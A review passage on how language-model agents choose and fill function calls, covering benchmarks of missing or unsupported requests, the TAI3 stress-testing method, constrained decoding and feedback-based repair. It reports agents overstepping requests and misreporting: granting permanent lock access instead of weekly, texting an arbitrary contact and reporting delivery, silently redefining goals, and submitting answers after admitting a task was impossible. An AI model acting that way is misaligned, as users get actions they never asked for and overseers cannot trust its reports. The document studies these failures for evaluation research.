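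In *Looking Is Not Picking*, models that called the wrong function had usually attended most to the correct function's description, and intervening on the later choice repaired most of the failures. This is the best evidence that models often could have chosen the right function when they called another. However, a model can attend to the right description because it shares words with the request, without understanding what the user wants.

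## What models do when a request is incomplete or cannot be met

If a model makes a call when a request is incomplete or unsupported, it has to guess or substitute something. Missing information was the leading cause of the τ-bench failures in *AGENTRX*. Other tests confirm that models often make the call even when they could ask, although most of these tests use requests on which a guess is likely to fail. Researchers blame how models learn from text, the examples in their training data, and rewards for finishing tasks. The evidence is strongest for rewards but incomplete for all three.

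### How often models ask

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Ask*, showed ten volunteers the APIs of 100 real services and had them write 1,000 requests. The team found that 56.0% of the faulty requests lacked key information, such as "Set an alarm to wake me up", which gives no time. Another 17.3% contained wrong information, 15.3% asked for something the API could not do, and 11.3% could refer to more than one thing. These percentages match 84, 26, 23 and 17 cases out of 150, so probably about 15% of all the requests were faulty. Ordinary users may leave out more because they never see the API.

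The team built the NoisyToolBench benchmark by rewriting 200 clear requests so that each had one of these faults. For five of the eight models, the table shows the percentage of cases in which the model asked the expected question or, for unsupported requests, told the user that it could not help. The prompt included an instruction to reason step by step but did not mention asking questions.

| Model | Missing information | Several possible meanings | Wrong information | Unsupported request |
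|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74 | 72 | 52 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 52 | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24 | 12 | 8 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each figure is probably based on 50 requests, so small differences mean little. A program decided whether a question was close enough to the expected one, and it may have rejected some good questions. The automatic scoring agreed with human annotators in 90% of the cases the team checked. Neither the small sample nor the rejection of good questions could explain why o3-mini never asked one.

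Agents also go ahead when a mistake could do harm. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced faults, such as a false assumption or a missing value, into the instructions for tasks that models could solve. Success fell by about 40%. The agents had special actions to ask a question or confirm a risky step, but in 70% of cases they took a high-risk action without clarifying first.

### Testing every parameter with TAI3

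NoisyToolBench is a fixed set of requests. *INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that writes new requests from an API's documentation and searches for ones that an agent mishandles. The program is called *TAI3* in the published version of the paper.

TAI3 takes one API parameter at a time and uses a language model to sort the values a user might give into valid, invalid and underspecified cases. The model then divides each group into partitions, sets of values that an agent should handle alike. For the payment date in a bill-paying function, 29 February in a leap year is a valid partition, 30 February belongs to an invalid one, and a request with no date is underspecified. The agent should carry out a valid request, reject an invalid request or warn the user, and ask the user about an underspecified request.

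For each partition, a model writes a simple everyday request, called a seed task. It then rewords the task to make it harder to interpret without changing what the user wants. For example, it may split an amount of money across two sentences so that the agent has to add the parts. A further prompt checks that each rewording preserves the intent. TAI3 also keeps a list of tricks that have worked and reuses them on similar parameters.

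Running an agent is slow, so TAI3 tries only the most promising rewordings. In one experiment it generated 15 and ran five. To rank them, a small language model estimates how easily the true intent can be recovered from each one:

score(u′) = Σᵢ log P(Iᵢ | u′, I₁, …, Iᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here u′ is the reworded request, I₁, I₂ and so on are the tokens of a written statement of the true intent, and θ stands for the small model's parameters. The small model takes the rewording and the statement so far, and gives a probability for the statement's next token. The score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. For a two-token statement, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 after one rewording would give a score of −0.33, while probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 after another would give −2.30. TAI3 would try the second rewording first, because a lower score means that the intent is harder to recover.

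A low score can also mean that the rewording obscured the intent so badly that a person would misread it too. The main safeguard against this is the check by a language model, so some of the errors TAI3 finds may be reasonable readings of a confusing request.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the three kinds of case with a smart lock and agents running on GPT-4o-mini. The lock's function `GrantGuestAccess` takes the guests' identifiers, a start time, an end time and a setting for permanent access. In the valid case, a user wanted to let Tom in for an hour the next morning, and the agent entered 29 February 2022, a date that does not exist. In the invalid case, a user asked for weekly recurring access, which the function does not support, and the agent granted permanent access instead. In the underspecified case, a user asked for access "tomorrow" without giving a time, and the agent granted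 it for the whole day.

The weekly request shows why an unsupported request can be more dangerous than a missing value. Permanent access lets the guest in for the weekly visits as planned, so the user may not notice that it also lets the guest in at every other time.

Feng and colleagues tested agents on 80 APIs with 233 parameters, using up to five requests per partition. The table gives the percentage of partitions in which TAI3 exposed at least one error by GPT-4o-mini.

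| Domain | Valid | Invalid | Underspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 61.0 | 73.2 | 65.9 |
| Healthcare | 55.3 | 57.4 | 57.4 |
| Smart home | 72.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| Logistics | 63.4 | 58.5 | 63.4 |
| Office | 64.0 | 57.3 | 74.0 |

These rates come from a search for failures, so they are a poor measure of how often an agent fails in everyday use. A partition counts toward the rate if at least one of five attempts produces an error, and TAI3 picks attempts that look difficult. If each attempt independently had a 19% chance of failing, five attempts would expose an error in about 65% of partitions, close to the figure for underspecified finance requests. The rate also depends on how well the program searches. With the same agent, a simpler method that reworded requests without the ranking or the list of tricks exposed errors in 41.5% of the valid finance partitions, compared with 61.0%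 for TAI3.

Valid requests led to errors about as often as the other two kinds. When an agent mishandles an underspecified request in this test, the cause may therefore be the wording rather than the missing information. The models date from 2024 and 2025. The more capable commercial models that Feng and colleagues tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, made fewer errors than the large open ones.

### Gaps that appear during the work

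Often nobody can tell from the request alone that something is missing. *HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks with such gaps. Annotators removed information, made it ambiguous or added a contradiction, creating 1,131 gaps, or nearly four per task. One database question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick a stop must be. The agent can ask questions by calling a function named `ask_human`. A language model plays the human and supplies the missing fact if the question is about one of the gaps, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

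Most gaps in a request become visible only as the agent explores the code or the database. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the request and `ask_human`.

The next table compares agents that received all the missing information at the start with agents that had to ask for it. A task counts as completed if one of three attempts succeeds. All figures are percentages.

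| Model | Database tasks, all information given | Database tasks, had to ask | Software tasks, all information given | Software tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

Later models did better, though in some cases only slightly. GPT-5.5 completed 27% of the database tasks and 32% of the software tasks when it had to ask, and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 39% and 15%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

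Completion rates make the agents seem to ask less often than they did, because an agent has to resolve every gap to complete a task. If Claude Opus 4.6 had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts. Given three attempts at each task, it would succeed at least once on a little over a third of tasks. Its actual score on the database tasks was 39.3%.

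Trinh and colleagues therefore also score the questions themselves. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolved by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that were relevant. Their measure, Ask-F1, combines the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of gaps in a request that an agent resolves, and precision, the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four out of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 asked too few questions, with a recall of 22.7% and a precision of 54.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher recall, 59.2%, but a precision of 35.6%.

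The benchmark can't show how often guessing goes wrong in ordinary work. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that the reference models almost never completed without asking, and they rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default.

A language model also sorted more than 3,600 failed runs by cause. In one, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges in a database. It dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind, without treating this as a change to the task. A query like this is valid and returns plausible results, but it is an intent error because it answers a different question.

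Among GPT-5.4's failures on database tasks with `ask_human` available, the judge attributed 96 to faulty reasoning and 21 to a wrong objective or invented information. In 15 of those 21, the agent had redefined the goal. The judge's labels were consistent when it repeated the labeling, but people checked only samples of them.

Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, sometimes submitted an answer even after acknowledging in its written reasoning that it was stuck or that the task was impossible. Among failures labelled as a wrong objective or invented information, this happened in 9 of 20 when `ask_human` was unavailable and 8 of 20 when it was available.

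### Substituting another action

A request can also become impossible to meet partway through, when a function that normally works returns an error. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) introduced WildAGTEval, a benchmark of 86 working functions with realistic complications. Some fail completely because of a system fault. Others reject the call but return a hint for working around the problem.

In one case, a user asked the agent to text the last person who had messaged them. The agent requested the last ten messages, and the service replied that it could retrieve only recent history. The agent should have tried again with a smaller number or explained the problem. Instead it looked up the user's contacts, chose John Hill because he was first in the list, sent him the message and reported that it had been delivered. The delivery report was accurate, but the agent had not done what the user asked.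 It mentioned why it had chosen him but did not wait for the user to object.

A user wanted an agent to play something on the bedroom television, but a complete system fault had taken down the function that lists the user's devices. The agent guessed several device numbers, and each call failed because no such device existed. If one of the numbers had been real, the agent might have started playback in another room or on somebody else's device.

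A judge model scored how closely the agents' responses to errors matched the recommended ones, on a scale of 1 to 5. The average across seven models was 3.72 for system faults and 2.77 for errors that came with a hint about a workaround. The scores don't show how often agents substituted another action and then reported success, which *Beyond Perfect APIs* describes only as occasional. In a separate test of three agents, two government AI safety institutes also found mismatches between what agents claimed and what they had done (Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, 2026).

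### Why models go ahead

Wang and colleagues attribute invented arguments to next-token training, in which a model learns to predict how existing text continues. Calls in that text usually have their arguments filled in. Once a model has started a call to a weather function and written the parameter name `location`, a city name is much more likely to come next than a question to the user. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2026) argues more broadly that models learn from text alone and that wording is an imperfect guide to what people want.

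No experiment in *Learning to Ask* isolates next-token training as the cause, and the review by Albayaydh and colleagues only repeats the claim. The benchmark's results suggest that this training can't be the whole explanation. All the models were trained this way, yet the rate at which they asked about missing information ranged from 0% to 74%. Instructions to ask when necessary raised o3-mini's rate from 0% to 78% with no further training. Next-token prediction may explain why a model fills the gap with something plausible once it has started a call, but other factors must also affect whether it starts the call.

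The examples used in later training may be one reason models make calls when a request is incomplete or cannot be met. If a list of functions is nearly always followed by a call in those examples, a model may learn to make one whenever it sees such a list. Some public data has this bias. ChatGPT generated the functions in API-Bank's training set first and then wrote requests for them, so unsupported requests are probably rare. Most benchmarks also assume clear and correct instructions, according to Bao and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues found no invalid requests in ToolEmu, one of the two existing benchmarks closest to their own.

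Albayaydh and colleagues note that models do well on BFCL when they only have to choose a function, but considerably worse when they also have to decide whether to call one. The models may have rarely seen examples of not calling a function during training, though the decision could simply be harder. The first explanation remains a plausible guess because none of these studies trained the same model on data with more and fewer such examples. The training data for the leading commercial models is not public.

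Rewards for finishing tasks could have the same effect. Suppose a guess has a 30% chance of being right. If training rewards only completed tasks and nobody is there to answer questions, guessing earns 0.3 on average and asking earns nothing. Trinh and colleagues argue that current training rewards completed tasks and answers that people prefer, but does not penalise a model for confidently solving the wrong problem. The NoisyToolBench results fit this account, since the two models that asked least, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, had both been trained extensively with rewards for correct answers, though they differ from the other models in many other ways.

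An experiment by Trinh and colleagues provides more direct evidence. They rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions, and it then asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. Rewards can therefore change the habit, but the experiment doesn't show that ordinary rewards create it. That would also require training a copy of the model on the same tasks with a reward for completion alone, and the team reports only a comparison with the model before training.

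### When a default is what the user wanted

Going ahead with an incomplete request is often right. People leave out details because they expect others to fill them in, and an assistant that asked about every one would be tiresome. In NoisyToolBench, a model is supposed to ask which film a user means by "The Matrix" because there are several versions, but most people would mean the 1999 film. Without asking, o3-mini made the expected call for 16% of the requests with missing information, so it could work out or guess some of the missing values.

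Whether to guess depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do. If p is the probability that the guess is right, L the cost of a wrong call and k the cost of a question, guessing is better when

(1 − p) × L < k

If a clarifying question takes ten seconds of the user's time and the model's guess is 95% likely to be right, guessing saves time on average when a mistake would waste less than 200 seconds. Looking up the weather for the wrong town wastes less than that. Cancelling the wrong meeting probably wastes more, because the other attendees get a notice and somebody has to arrange the meeting again. The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of how likely the guess is to be right, and a model that overestimates this will guess too often.

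The function's schema can help separate the two cases. If an optional parameter is missing, the model usually doesn't need to ask about it. For example, the message in `cancel_event` is optional because a user can cancel a meeting without explaining why. Similarly, TAI3 creates no underspecified case for a parameter that accepts an empty value. But a schema can't settle every case. A weather function may require a location, and the user's current location will usually do if the application can supply it. The time of an alarm has no comparable default.

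Researchers also disagree about how much freedom an agent should have. *Beyond Perfect APIs* expects an agent to infer a sensible unit when a thermostat's documentation doesn't specify one. When the weather service has no data for Paris, it recommends looking up nearby places and mentions Lyon and Marseille, which are hundreds of kilometres away. Feng and colleagues are stricter. In their example for the bill-paying function, 06/15/2025 is an invalid date because the function requires a different format. Most users would want the agent to convert the date without comment, but under the rule for invalid requests it should reject the date or give a warning.

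Full-day access to the smart lock is a borderline case. Feng and colleagues count it as an error because the user may have had a shorter period in mind. It would probably satisfy a user expecting a friend at an unknown hour, but might not satisfy one expecting a plumber.

Defaults are less useful for unsupported requests, because no choice of arguments does what the user asked, but a substitute may still help. The smart-lock agent could have offered to grant access for only the coming week's visit, which the function allows. Unlike permanent access, this would grant less than the user asked for, and the user would find out when the guest could not get in the following week.

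## What format checks and execution can and cannot catch

Developers can rule out most invalid calls during generation with constrained decoding, which prevents a model from naming a function that doesn't exist or leaving out a required argument. Executing the call exposes some of the remaining errors. But neither method compares the call with what the user asked for. In tests, many valid calls still did the wrong thing, and constraints hid some failures that would otherwise have been visible.

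### How constrained decoding works

The software first converts the function schemas into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every acceptable output. A simplified grammar for the invented calendar might look like this:

```
call     ::= list | cancel | decline
list     ::= {"name": "list_events", "arguments": {"start": string, "end": string}}
cancel   ::= {"name": "cancel_event", "arguments": {"event_id": string message}}
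decline  ::= {"name": "decline_event", "arguments": {"event_id": string}}
message  ::= nothing | , "message": string
string   ::= any text in quotation marks
```

The model then generates the call one token at a time, with an extra check at each step:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The software checks whether the text so far, followed by that token, could still become an output that the grammar allows.
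3. It sets the probability of every token that fails this check to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. It picks a token from those that remain and repeats the process.

If pⱼ is the model's probability for token j, and mⱼ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a forbidden one, the new probability is

p′ⱼ = mⱼpⱼ / Σₖ mₖpₖ

Suppose a model has looked up the Friday meeting with Dana and is about to name the function that will cancel it. The probabilities below are invented, and each function name counts as one token for simplicity.

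| Function name | Model's probability | Allowed? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| `remove_meeting` | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| `decline_event` | 0.25 | Yes | 0.50 |
| `cancel_event` | 0.20 | Yes | 0.40 |
| `list_events` | 0.05 | Yes | 0.10 |

If the software always picks the most likely token, it writes `remove_meeting` without the constraint, and the calendar returns an error. With the constraint, it writes `decline_event`, which is valid but leaves the meeting in place for Dana. `decline_event` is still 1.25 times as likely as `cancel_event`, because the grammar contains no information about the request.

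The constraint can also lead to the right call. If the model starts to write the invented name `cancel_meeting`, the grammar allows `cancel` but not `_meeting`, so the model has to continue with `_event`.

Constraining a model's output to the schema can force it to guess a required argument. If a user has two meetings with Dana and doesn't say which one to cancel, an unconstrained model might leave out `event_id`, and a validator would reject the call. Under the constraint, a model that has started a `cancel_event` call can't finish without writing some identifier. It can avoid guessing only by asking the user before it starts the call.

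### What OpenAI and Anthropic guarantee

Both companies offer constrained decoding as a setting. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, the setting guarantees that the arguments follow the schema and that the function is one of those available. Its example is a booking system that needs the number of passengers as an integer. Without the setting, the model might write "two" or "2" as text. With it, according to the guide, the call "always contains `passengers: 2`". But the schema only requires an integer, so a call for three passengers would also satisfy it.

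OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guarantees that the model won't omit a required field or invent a value outside a fixed list. It also says that the output may not match the schema if the model refuses a request for safety reasons or reaches its token limit, and that some schema features are unavailable. Neither company's guarantee covers whether the model chose the function and arguments the user wanted.

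The improvement in format can be large. OpenAI's 2024 announcement, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, reports that GPT-4o scored 100% on following complex schemas, while an older GPT-4 model scored less than 40%. OpenAI had also trained the newer model to understand such schemas better, so constrained decoding wasn't the only difference.

### How constraints change the mix of errors

Constraints can make a model more accurate and still increase the number of valid but wrong calls. Suppose that, in response to 100 requests, a model makes 40 correct calls, 40 malformed or hallucinated calls, and 20 valid calls that do the wrong thing. If constraints turn the 40 invalid calls into 24 correct ones and 16 valid but wrong ones, correct calls rise from 40 to 64, and valid but wrong calls rise from 20 to 36.

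| | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 64 |
| Malformed or hallucinated | 40 | 0 |
| Valid but wrong | 20 | 36 |
| Valid but wrong, as a share of failures | 33% | 100% |

Accuracy rises from 40% to 64%, but every failure is now a valid call. An analyst who looked only at the failures might conclude that the model had become worse at understanding users, although only the decoding method had changed.

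The change could even do more harm than good. If a rejected call does the user harm *a* and a wrong call that goes through does harm *b*, the total harm is 40a + 20b without constraints and 36b with them. Constraints therefore increase the total harm if b is more than 2.5 times a. A wrong weather lookup may do little more harm than an error message, but cancelling the wrong meeting could easily do more than 2.5 times as much.

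### Tests on real web APIs

*Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2025) introduced WAPIIBench, a set of 395 tasks for Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. Each task needs a different endpoint, which is a web address combined with a method such as GET or POST and works like a function. Models had to complete JavaScript code that would send the right request, without seeing the API's documentation. In the harder version they chose the endpoint and the arguments, while in the easier version the code already contained the endpoint.

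The test software intercepted each request before it reached the service. It compared the request with a reference and with the API's specification, so it could distinguish requests that violated the specification from valid requests that didn't do the task. The best of the 21 open models, Code Llama 70B, got 30% of the harder tasks and 40% of the easier ones right. GPT-4o got 60% and 77% right.

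Most models produced code that ran at least 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the requests were right. The test software could run a request to an address that doesn't exist, which a real service would reject. When GPT-4o's code ran in the harder version, 9% of the requests went to such addresses. Another 13% went to real addresses that were wrong for the task, which a check against the specification alone would not catch.

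Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* by testing constrained decoding on the same tasks with 23 open models, all from 2024 or earlier. They converted each API's specification into rules that narrow the model's options. The model chooses a method, then an address that accepts it, then parameters that belong to that endpoint, and finally values of the right type. It can't close the list of arguments until it has supplied all the required ones.

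With these constraints, none of the requests that ran used an illegal endpoint or argument. In the easier version, legal requests rose from about 59% to 85% of tasks, and correct requests rose from 26% to 57%, so 28% of tasks still had requests that were legal but wrong. In the harder version, the average share of correct requests rose from 13% to 28%.

The averages for the harder version understate the improvement because they cover different sets of models. Seven models produced no runnable code without constraints, so they count only towards the average with constraints. For the 16 models with results in both conditions, the average rose from 12% to 32%.

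The next table shows the outcomes of requests in the harder version as percentages of all tasks. The last column covers Code Llama 70B without constraints, when the prompt included documentation for the five endpoints that best matched the task.

| Outcome | 16 models, unaided | 16 models, constrained | Code Llama 70B, unaided | Code Llama 70B, constrained | Code Llama 70B, with documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
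| Correct | 12 | 32 | 30 | 50 | 42 |
| Right endpoint, wrong arguments | 26 | 13 | 29 | 7 | 46 |
| Real endpoint, wrong for the task | 22 | 36 | 14 | 24 | 8 |
| Endpoint that does not exist | 31 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 4 |
| No runnable code | 8 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 0 |

With constraints, the models chose a real but wrong endpoint in 36% of tasks, up from 22% without them. These selection errors rose from about a quarter of all failures to just over half, much as in the invented calculation. The models had the same tasks in both conditions, so the increase doesn't show that they understood the tasks less well. Constraints stopped the models from using endpoints that don't exist, and in many cases they probably chose a real but wrong one instead.

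Constraints helped more with arguments than with endpoints. Code Llama 70B found the right endpoint in 59% of tasks without constraints and 57% with them, but with constraints it then got the arguments wrong much less often.

Documentation had the opposite effect. Code Llama 70B found the right endpoint in 88% of tasks, but it often got the arguments wrong. Maninger and colleagues found that documentation led most models to add optional parameters the task didn't need. One common example was Asana's `opt_pretty`, which only makes the response easier for a person to read. The comparison with the reference counts the extra parameter as an error, but few users would mind it, so some of the 46% may be harmless.

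In the harder version, DeepSeek-Coder 33B with both documentation and constraints had the highest score, 67%. In the easier version, adding documentation to constraints lowered average correctness by 14% in relative terms.

Constraints also made more code fail to run. With them, Code Llama 70B had 75 such failures. The model didn't finish the request in 38 cases, the code crashed in 34, and the search for an allowed token took too long in 3. The check at each step ensures only that the text could still become a legal request, not that the model will complete it. Maninger and colleagues suggest that blocking tokens may also distort the model's probabilities, leading it to continue in ways that would otherwise have been unlikely.

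The researchers also tested 28 tasks based on real code from GitHub. Constraints again raised correctness on average, but in the harder version it fell for 6 of the 23 models. Each task counts for 3.6 percentage points, so a difference of one or two tasks could explain some of these drops. Individual models' scores on the larger set also vary with the prompt. GPT-4o's unaided score on the easier version was 77% in the first study and 59% in the second, after changes the researchers call minor.

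Constraints would probably help agents less, because agents usually have the function descriptions in the prompt and don't have to recall web addresses. In MCP-Atlas, for example, malformed calls were the main cause of only 6.9% of failures.

### When the service reports success

Executing a call can reveal errors that a schema check misses. For example, Google Calendar limits a page of results to 250 entries, but the limit appears only in a parameter's description. A grammar built from the schema would allow a request for 500, so the service has to enforce the limit.

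Execution is less useful when the service accepts a wrong call. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which a user wanted the average exchange rate of the Japanese yen in July. GPT-4 Turbo called `latest_get`, which returns the current rate, instead of `timeseries_get`. The service returned status code 200, which means success, so AutoFeedback, their correction system, had no error message to look up in the documentation. Its check before execution didn't help either, because its function retriever also recommended `latest_get`.

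The system's feedback indicated that the result didn't meet the user's needs, but not what was wrong, and the model kept calling the same function. Liu and colleagues suggest that a person could step in by either reminding the model that the user wants the average for July or calling `timeseries_get` directly.

The result showed a current rate rather than an average for July, so a program or model that compared it with the request could have detected the mismatch. Detecting a mismatch is harder when a call changes something and returns only a confirmation, as happens when Microsoft's calendar service cancels a meeting.

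Agents often finish a task without any obvious breakdown and still get it wrong. *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 127 tasks involving Notion, GitHub, files, databases and web browsers. After each run, a program checked whether the files, pages or records were in the required state. The paper separated explicit failures, such as a malformed call, an early stop or too many steps, from implicit failures, in which the run ended normally but the result failed the check.

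Implicit failures made up over 80% of failures for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and for Kimi K2, 66% for GPT-4.1 and 52% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Malformed calls made up about 10% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures. These models are now more than a year old. Implicit failures include much more than misread intent. Wu and colleagues attribute them to faulty reasoning, poor planning, ineffective tool use and difficulty with long contexts, often combined.

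As with the causes of failure in MCP-Atlas, a larger share of failures doesn't necessarily mean more failures of that kind. Implicit failures made up a larger share of GPT-5's failures than of Gemini 2.5 Flash's, but GPT-5 failed about 48% of its runs and Gemini failed 91%. Implicit failures therefore affected between 39% and 48% of GPT-5's runs and about 47% of Gemini's.

The final check could detect these failures because experts had already specified what counted as a correct result. Each task took three to five hours of expert work, and the checking programs averaged 210 lines of code. Experts also altered the final state by hand to make sure each program could distinguish success from failure. This much work is practical for a benchmark, but not for every request an assistant receives.

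## Retrieval, corrective feedback and automatic repair

Outside a benchmark, software has no reference call to check against, so it needs another stand-in for the user's intent. AutoFeedback uses the function whose description most resembles the request. Other systems use generated example requests, records of past mistakes or a second model's assessment. Several of these remedies have raised accuracy greatly, but few researchers counted selection errors both before and after applying them. It is therefore often unclear whether the models chose functions better or made fewer mistakes of other kinds.

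### How AutoFeedback works

Liu and colleagues built two loops around the model. The static loop checks a call before the application sends it, and the dynamic loop starts after the service responds.

The static loop begins with a function retriever. A small language model turns the user's request u and each function's description d into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and scores how similar they are:

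M(u, d) = S, where 0 ≤ S ≤ 1

The system keeps the k highest-scoring functions, and Liu and colleagues generally set k to 1. For the request to cancel the Friday meeting with Dana, the description "Cancel a meeting that the user organizes" would probably score highest, so `cancel_event` would be the only function name that passes the check.

With k = 1, the whole procedure runs roughly as follows:

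```
best = the function whose description is most similar to the request
call = the model's first attempt

STATIC LOOP (at most 3 rounds of feedback)
while the call has a fault on this list:
    it does not parse                        -> report E1
    its function is not best, and the name
        belongs to another function          -> report E2.1, misread intent
        differs from a real name in style    -> report E2.2 and the real name
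        resembles a real name in meaning     -> report E2.3 and the real name
    the function has no such parameter       -> report E3
    an argument has the wrong type           -> report E4.1
    call = the model's next attempt

DYNAMIC LOOP (at most 2 rounds of feedback)
response = the result of sending the call
while the response does not meet the user's needs:
    passage = the most relevant part of the documentation
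    call = the model's next attempt, given the response and passage
    response = the result of sending the call
```

The published pseudocode for the dynamic loop resends the old call instead of the new one. This is evidently a mistake, so the version above follows the paper's description.

Each kind of fault has its own prompt. If the model invents a function name, the prompt identifies the name as the error, lists the causes that the system has already ruled out, suggests the similar real name and includes an instruction to generate a new call.

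The dynamic loop deals with uninformative responses. When a route planner rejects reversed coordinates with only the code 20000, the system searches the documentation and finds that longitude comes before latitude. The model receives this information along with the response, then uses the ReAct method to write brief reasoning and make a new call.

The dynamic loop also needs someone to decide whether the response meets the user's needs, and in Liu and colleagues' design the user does this. The user can supply the information that a status code lacks, but only after the call has taken effect.

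### What the feedback achieved

The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed correctly. API-Bank and MP-API had no working servers, so Liu and colleagues could test only the static loop on them.

| Dataset | Model | No feedback | Static | Dynamic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolAlpaca-single | GPT-4 Turbo | 84.48 | 90.52 | 95.69 | 100.00 |
| ToolAlpaca-single | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.69 | 87.07 | 90.52 | 97.41 |
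| ToolAlpaca-single | LLaMA-2-7B | 34.48 | 64.66 | 57.76 | 75.00 |
| ToolAlpaca-mix | GPT-4 Turbo | 75.37 | 87.31 | 88.06 | 96.27 |
| API-Bank | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.52 | 83.56 | – | – |
| MP-API | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42.48 | 61.48 | – | – |

On the 116 tasks in ToolAlpaca-single, GPT-4 Turbo failed 18 without feedback and none with both loops. A GPT-4 model, rather than a program, judged from the calls and responses whether they met the user's requirements. Three human experts who rated the same results gave GPT-4 Turbo an average of 98.85%, so the GPT-4 judge overestimated success only slightly.

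Much of the improvement from the dynamic loop doesn't depend on the documentation. On ToolAlpaca-single, the loop raised GPT-3.5 Turbo from 70.69% to 84.48% without the documentation, and to 90.52% when the system also retrieved relevant passages. Learning that an attempt has failed, seeing the response and trying again is a large advantage over a single attempt. An application that runs without a user watching would not have that advantage.

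Liu and colleagues also compared the static loop with other methods, using GPT-3.5 Turbo on API-Bank. LMQL gives the model a template to fill in. DTG has the model check its own output for errors, and Reflexion gives it only a success or failure signal. The fourth row shows a version of AutoFeedback that reports only the broad category of error. All figures are percentages of calls. The table omits wrong parameter names (E3), which occurred in under 0.1% of calls with every method.

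| Method | E2: wrong function name | E4: other errors, mostly in values | E1: no parseable call | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMQL | 2.2 | 29.4 | 14.0 | 54.4 |
| DTG | 2.5 | 17.9 | 1.1 | 78.4 |
| Reflexion | 3.5 | 19.2 | 0.7 | 76.4 |
| AutoFeedback, broad categories | 1.6 | 16.3 | 1.0 | 81.0 |
| AutoFeedback | 0.9 | 14.6 | 0.9 | 83.6 |

AutoFeedback left the fewest wrong function names (E2), but E2 includes invented and misspelt names as well as selection errors, and the table has no row for the model without help. Results for LLaMA-2-7B on the same dataset are better evidence that AutoFeedback can reduce selection errors. After one round, it had reduced the errors for which it gives specific feedback, including selection errors (E2.1), while DTG had increased E2.1.

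Nearly 90% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's remaining failures with AutoFeedback were in E4, where the static loop can check only an argument's type, so it would miss a call that cancels the wrong meeting with Dana.

### When the retriever is wrong

If the retriever ranks the wrong function first, the static loop rejects a model's correct choice and passes the model only if it switches to the wrong function. The loop also misses an error when the retriever makes the same mistake as the model, as in the currency-rate case.

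If a model always follows the retriever's feedback, its final choice is right exactly when the retriever is right. A strong model that would choose correctly 95% of the time on its own therefore drops to 90% if the retriever is right 90% of the time. The same small retriever would improve a weaker model whose own accuracy is below 90%.

The API-Bank results may overstate how well the retriever would work in practice. ChatGPT invented the functions and wrote the requests to fit them, so the requests probably resemble the functions' descriptions. Real users often haven't seen the documentation and may use quite different words.

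Tasks that need several calls cause another problem. The right first call for the Friday request is `list_events`, but the description of `cancel_event` is more similar to the request. A system that accepts only the top-ranked function would reject this call too. Raising k would allow it, but would also allow more of the wrong functions.

### Retrieval by intention

Users usually state a goal, while developers describe an operation, so matching requests directly to function descriptions can fail. In *SING*, Shi, Gao and colleagues (2026) added a layer of goals between requests and functions. They collected 7,471 functions from 779 Model Context Protocol servers. A language model wrote example requests for each function, extended some into multi-step tasks, and reduced them to short goals made of a verb and an object. The system then linked each goal to the functions that serve it, and linked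 functions that are often used together.

When a request arrives, the agent splits it into subtasks, and it can search again as it learns more. SING first selects promising servers and then scores each of their functions t for a subtask x:

score(t | x) = sim(x, description of t) + max sim(x, goals linked to t) + g(t)

Here sim measures similarity in meaning, and g(t) measures how strongly the network of links connects t to the goals and functions that match the request. A user who asks to "get out of" a meeting may use words closer to a goal such as "skip meeting" than to the description of `decline_event`.

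Shi and colleagues scored each method on each task by the rank of the first relevant server, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. On tasks from the MCP-Universe benchmark, with all 779 servers to search, a single similarity search averaged 0.18, an earlier agent method called MCP-Zero averaged 0.29 and SING averaged 0.51. The similarity search therefore put a relevant server first in at most 18% of tasks. Ranking servers differs from ranking the functions of one API, but the result suggests that AutoFeedback's rule of accepting only the top candidate would work badly with a large catalogue.

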